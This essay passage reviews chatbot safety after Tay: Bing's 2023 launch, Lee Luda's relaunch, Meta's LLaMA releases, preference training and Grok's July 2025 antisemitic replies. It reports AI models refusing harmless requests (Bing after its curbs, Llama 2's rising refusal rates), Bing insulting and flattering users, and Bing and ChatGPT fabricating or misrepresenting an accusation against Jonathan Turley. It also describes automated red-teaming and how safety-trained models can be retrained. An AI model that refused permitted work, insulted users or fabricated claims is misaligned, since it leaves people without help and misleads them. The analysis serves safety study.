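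This is good advice for a bot that takes pizza orders, because a customer loses nothing if it refuses to discuss Islam. A companion such as Zo is supposed to talk about the user's life, which for many people includes religion. The training page describes open conversation as "high-risk" and in need of a lot of preparation and monitoring, but its main advice is to narrow the subject, which would make a companion useless to some of its users.

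The guidelines are also voluntary, as Cheng made clear, so their publication does not establish that anyone followed them.

### What Microsoft said about Tay when it launched Bing's chatbot

Microsoft added a chatbot built with OpenAI technology to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, said on a podcast that the lesson of Tay had been to "get serious" about safety and ethics, not to give up on trying again. *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Scott calling Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for this work. He added that staff had resisted the OpenAI technology less than one might expect because they knew how to prepare it for release.

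Sarah Bird, who led the engineering side of Microsoft's responsible AI department, called Tay "a very important learning experience". CTech's *Bird's eye view*, an interview from August 2023, says the company set up the department because of Tay. Satya Nadella had earlier said at the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh* that designers are responsible for the AI they create, according to IT Pro's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*.

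These accounts may be sincere, but they also suited Microsoft in 2023, when it was selling a new chatbot and had to explain Tay's embarrassing failure. Bird was more candid about the early results. She said the first version of the company's internal standard, written in 2019, told teams to make systems fair but gave little guidance on how, and that teams struggled to apply it.

Nadella still supported testing in public. O'Brien (2023), in *Microsoft CEO says it’s important for AI to have ‘human preferences’*, quotes him as saying of social norms that "you're not going to do that in a lab". Peter Lee had made the same argument in his apology for Tay. But Microsoft had changed how it opened its system to the public, and its *The new Bing* (2023) describes the new approach.

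| | Tay, 2016 | Bing's chatbot, 2023 | Could the public check the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone on three platforms | Waiting list, with a Microsoft account | Yes |
| Testing | User studies and unspecified stress tests | Testers who tried to produce harmful replies | No |
| Filtering | "A lot of filtering" | Classifiers for users' messages and replies | Partly, by trying it |
| Sources | None shown | Links to web pages | Yes |
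| Length of a chat | No known limit | A limited number of turns, added after launch | Yes |

If Microsoft's description is accurate, the testing is the most important change. Lee never said whether anyone had tried to make Tay say something vile. Microsoft states that testers worked on Bing's underlying model in the late summer of 2022 with the "specific intention" of producing harmful responses, and that other testers later attacked the finished chatbot.

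Microsoft also automated some of its testing, which allowed it to repeat the tests whenever it changed the chatbot. Specialists wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, and a second chatbot used them to play a user. GPT-4 then labelled the conversations, following guidelines that Microsoft's staff revised until its labels largely agreed with people's. Bird said the guidelines on hate speech alone ran to 20 pages. The document explains how Microsoft calculated the rate of harmful content but doesn't give the rate, so readers can't tell how well the filters worked.

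Despite these preparations, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted some of the more than a million people who tried it in its first two weeks and declared its love for others. Bird said the technology was "not fully tested until it reached the users". The strange behaviour tended to appear after 15 or more questions, according to CTech. O'Brien (2023), in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I*, reports that Microsoft responded by limiting the length of chats. The chatbot also began to decline questions it would have answered a week earlier, including technical ones about how it worked.

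Microsoft could easily have tested very long conversations without involving the public. Its limit on turns was a crude remedy because it also interrupted people who were having long, sensible chats. Still, Microsoft corrected the problem within days while keeping the service running, and the waiting list reduced the number of people who saw the worst version.

Microsoft tried to reduce fabrication in its Bing chatbot by giving it text from high-ranking search results and instructions to base its answers on them. The company warned that the chatbot might still add information the pages did not contain, especially in calculations and in answers about financial data, dates or prices. In April 2023 ChatGPT falsely accused the law professor Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Turley wrote a column saying the accusation was false. When a reporter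 asked Bing the same question, it repeated the accusation and, as CTech notes, cited Turley's column as one of its sources. Bing had misrepresented a real source rather than inventing one, as Galactica had.

### Lee Luda returns

Scatter Lab had more to replace than Microsoft did, because it had promised to discard both Luda's response database and its conversation model. Koo reports that in January 2021 the company also promised to keep the chats of users who asked for deletion out of future models. By that August it was already preparing a comeback. 채's interview with Kim Jong-yoon includes the claim that Luda had been the only friend who loved and encouraged some users, which, if true, helps explain why anyone wanted it back.

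Scatter Lab tested the new Luda with users during 2022 and officially relaunched it that October. The main change was that a language model now wrote the replies. The company said it had pseudonymised the conversations used for training. It also warned or blocked persistent offenders, added a model that used context to detect abuse, and published ethics principles on matters such as diversity and data protection.

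Because the software now composes its replies, it no longer sends one person's old messages to strangers, which was the most direct privacy problem. A language model can still memorise parts of its training text, so that text has to be pseudonymised well. The developers also can no longer check every possible reply in advance, which makes abuse detection much more important than it was in 2020.

Scatter Lab reportedly found that over 99 percent of the new Luda's replies in its own tests were safe. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because paid raters found 1.1 percent of BlenderBot 3's replies inappropriate, which would make Meta's chatbot nearly 99 percent safe by that standard. A 99 percent rate would also mean more if the test users had been trying to provoke Luda than if they had been making small talk. The company chose the test messages and defined "safe", and no independent test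 of the new Luda seems to have been published.

The ethics principles are a statement of intentions. Outsiders could check that Luda no longer gave the old replies, but not the pseudonymisation, because that would require seeing the data. There has been no scandal on the scale of 2021 since the relaunch. This is mildly encouraging, though the new Luda also had less press attention.

Luda's present status is unclear, and Scatter Lab's best-known product is now Zeta, an app on which people chat with many fictional characters. It passed two million users within a year, and more than 80 percent of them are in their teens or twenties, according to Asia Business Daily's *High User Immersion on Scatter Lab's AI Platform 'Zeta'*. The app is for people aged 14 and over, and Korean law requires a guardian's consent for anyone younger. The reporter who tried it found profanity "rampant" and some of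 the subjects provocative. One reporter's impressions are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they don't suggest that Scatter Lab applied the caution of the 2022 relaunch to everything it made afterwards.

### Meta restricts LLaMA, then opens Llama 2

Meta released LLaMA, its next major language model, in February 2023, three months after closing the Galactica demo. It did not offer a public demo of LLaMA. Anyone had been able to download Galactica, but researchers had to apply for a copy of LLaMA. Meta decided on applications case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use.

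Requiring an application form and offering no website looks like a lesson from Galactica, and some of the people involved drew that lesson. Joelle Pineau later told VentureBeat that expectations of Galactica had run too far ahead of the research. Ross Taylor regretted the unchecked model and the product-like website. This approach would have dealt with both problems.

Months before Galactica, Meta had already made researchers apply for access to OPT-175B and the largest version of BlenderBot 3. LLaMA's access terms may therefore have been a return to the company's usual practice. The lack of a LLaMA demo is better evidence that Meta had learned something from Galactica, since Galactica's demo had caused the trouble.

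About a week after the release, somebody posted a link to LLaMA's files on 4chan, and anyone could then download the model without applying. Requiring applications could slow misuse a little, but it could not control who got the model unless every researcher who received the files kept them private.

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, including most businesses. The base versions simply continued text, as Galactica had. Meta trained the chat versions further to answer helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. The company gave up on controlling access and put more work into how the model behaved by default. This training protects ordinary users who download a chat version, but it does little to stop someone who wants racist essays, since they can use a base version or retrain a chat version.

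### Training on people's preferences

The extra training relied on people's judgments of complete replies. OpenAI had used the method for InstructGPT in 2022, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a person chooses the better one.
2. A reward model learns from many such choices to give each reply a score.
3. Further training adjusts the language model so that it writes replies with higher scores, without straying too far from its original way of writing.

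The reward model's scores are set up so that the difference between them predicts the person's choice. If reply A scores a and reply B scores b, then

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent.

Preference training teaches a model from people's choices between possible replies. For example, Zo could answer the message about being bullied for being Muslim with "i really have no interest in chatting about religion" or by asking what happened, and most people would prefer the second. After enough comparisons like this, the model learns to be sympathetic when someone mentions their religion, and it can learn from other comparisons to argue with someone who insults a religion. A word list can't distinguish these cases. A safety classifier that reads the whole conversation might, but it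 can only block a bad reply, whereas preference training makes a good one more likely. BlenderBot 3x used a related method to learn from good and bad replies.

Developers added preference training and kept their filters. Bing's chatbot used classifiers as well as a trained model, because training makes bad replies less likely but does not prevent them all.

It also brought back Zo's problem in a milder form. If the people comparing replies penalize harmful answers much more heavily than needless refusals, the model learns to refuse any request that looks even slightly dangerous. In its Llama 2 paper, Meta reported that as it added safety examples to the training, the refusal rate for ordinary harmless requests stayed at or below about 0.05 percent, but the rate for harmless requests written to sound dangerous rose from 15 to 27 percent. One such request was for a recipe for "Christmas crack",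 a sweet.

The refusals fall unevenly across users, so the 0.05 percent figure makes the problem look smaller than it is for some of them. A history teacher who asks about Nazi propaganda may get refusals every week, while somebody who asks about recipes and train times may never get one. A developer who measures only the average will miss this, just as Microsoft could have looked at Zo's 100 million conversations and concluded that nearly everyone was happy. People also tend to like replies that agree with them, so preference training can encourage the yea-sayer effect unless developers tell the raters to watch for it.

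### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in public replies on X, formerly Twitter. In its apology, xAI blamed a change to the software around the language model, which had been active for 16 hours. According to xAI, the change added instructions telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist posts. If this is right, Grok most resembles Tay, which also repeated other people's hatred, though Tay's users dictated the words and Grok generated its own. The cause was not a database of private messages, as with Luda, and hostile users did not need to retrain anything. BlenderBot 3 also tended to go along with hateful messages, but Meta had tried to suppress that tendency, while xAI had accidentally instructed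 Grok to do it. This is the company's own account, and the new instructions may not explain every post. Even so, xAI would very probably have found the problem before its users did if it had sent Grok a few hundred antisemitic posts after adding the instructions and read the replies. Microsoft had already written in 2023 that it measured harmful content again each time its chatbot changed.
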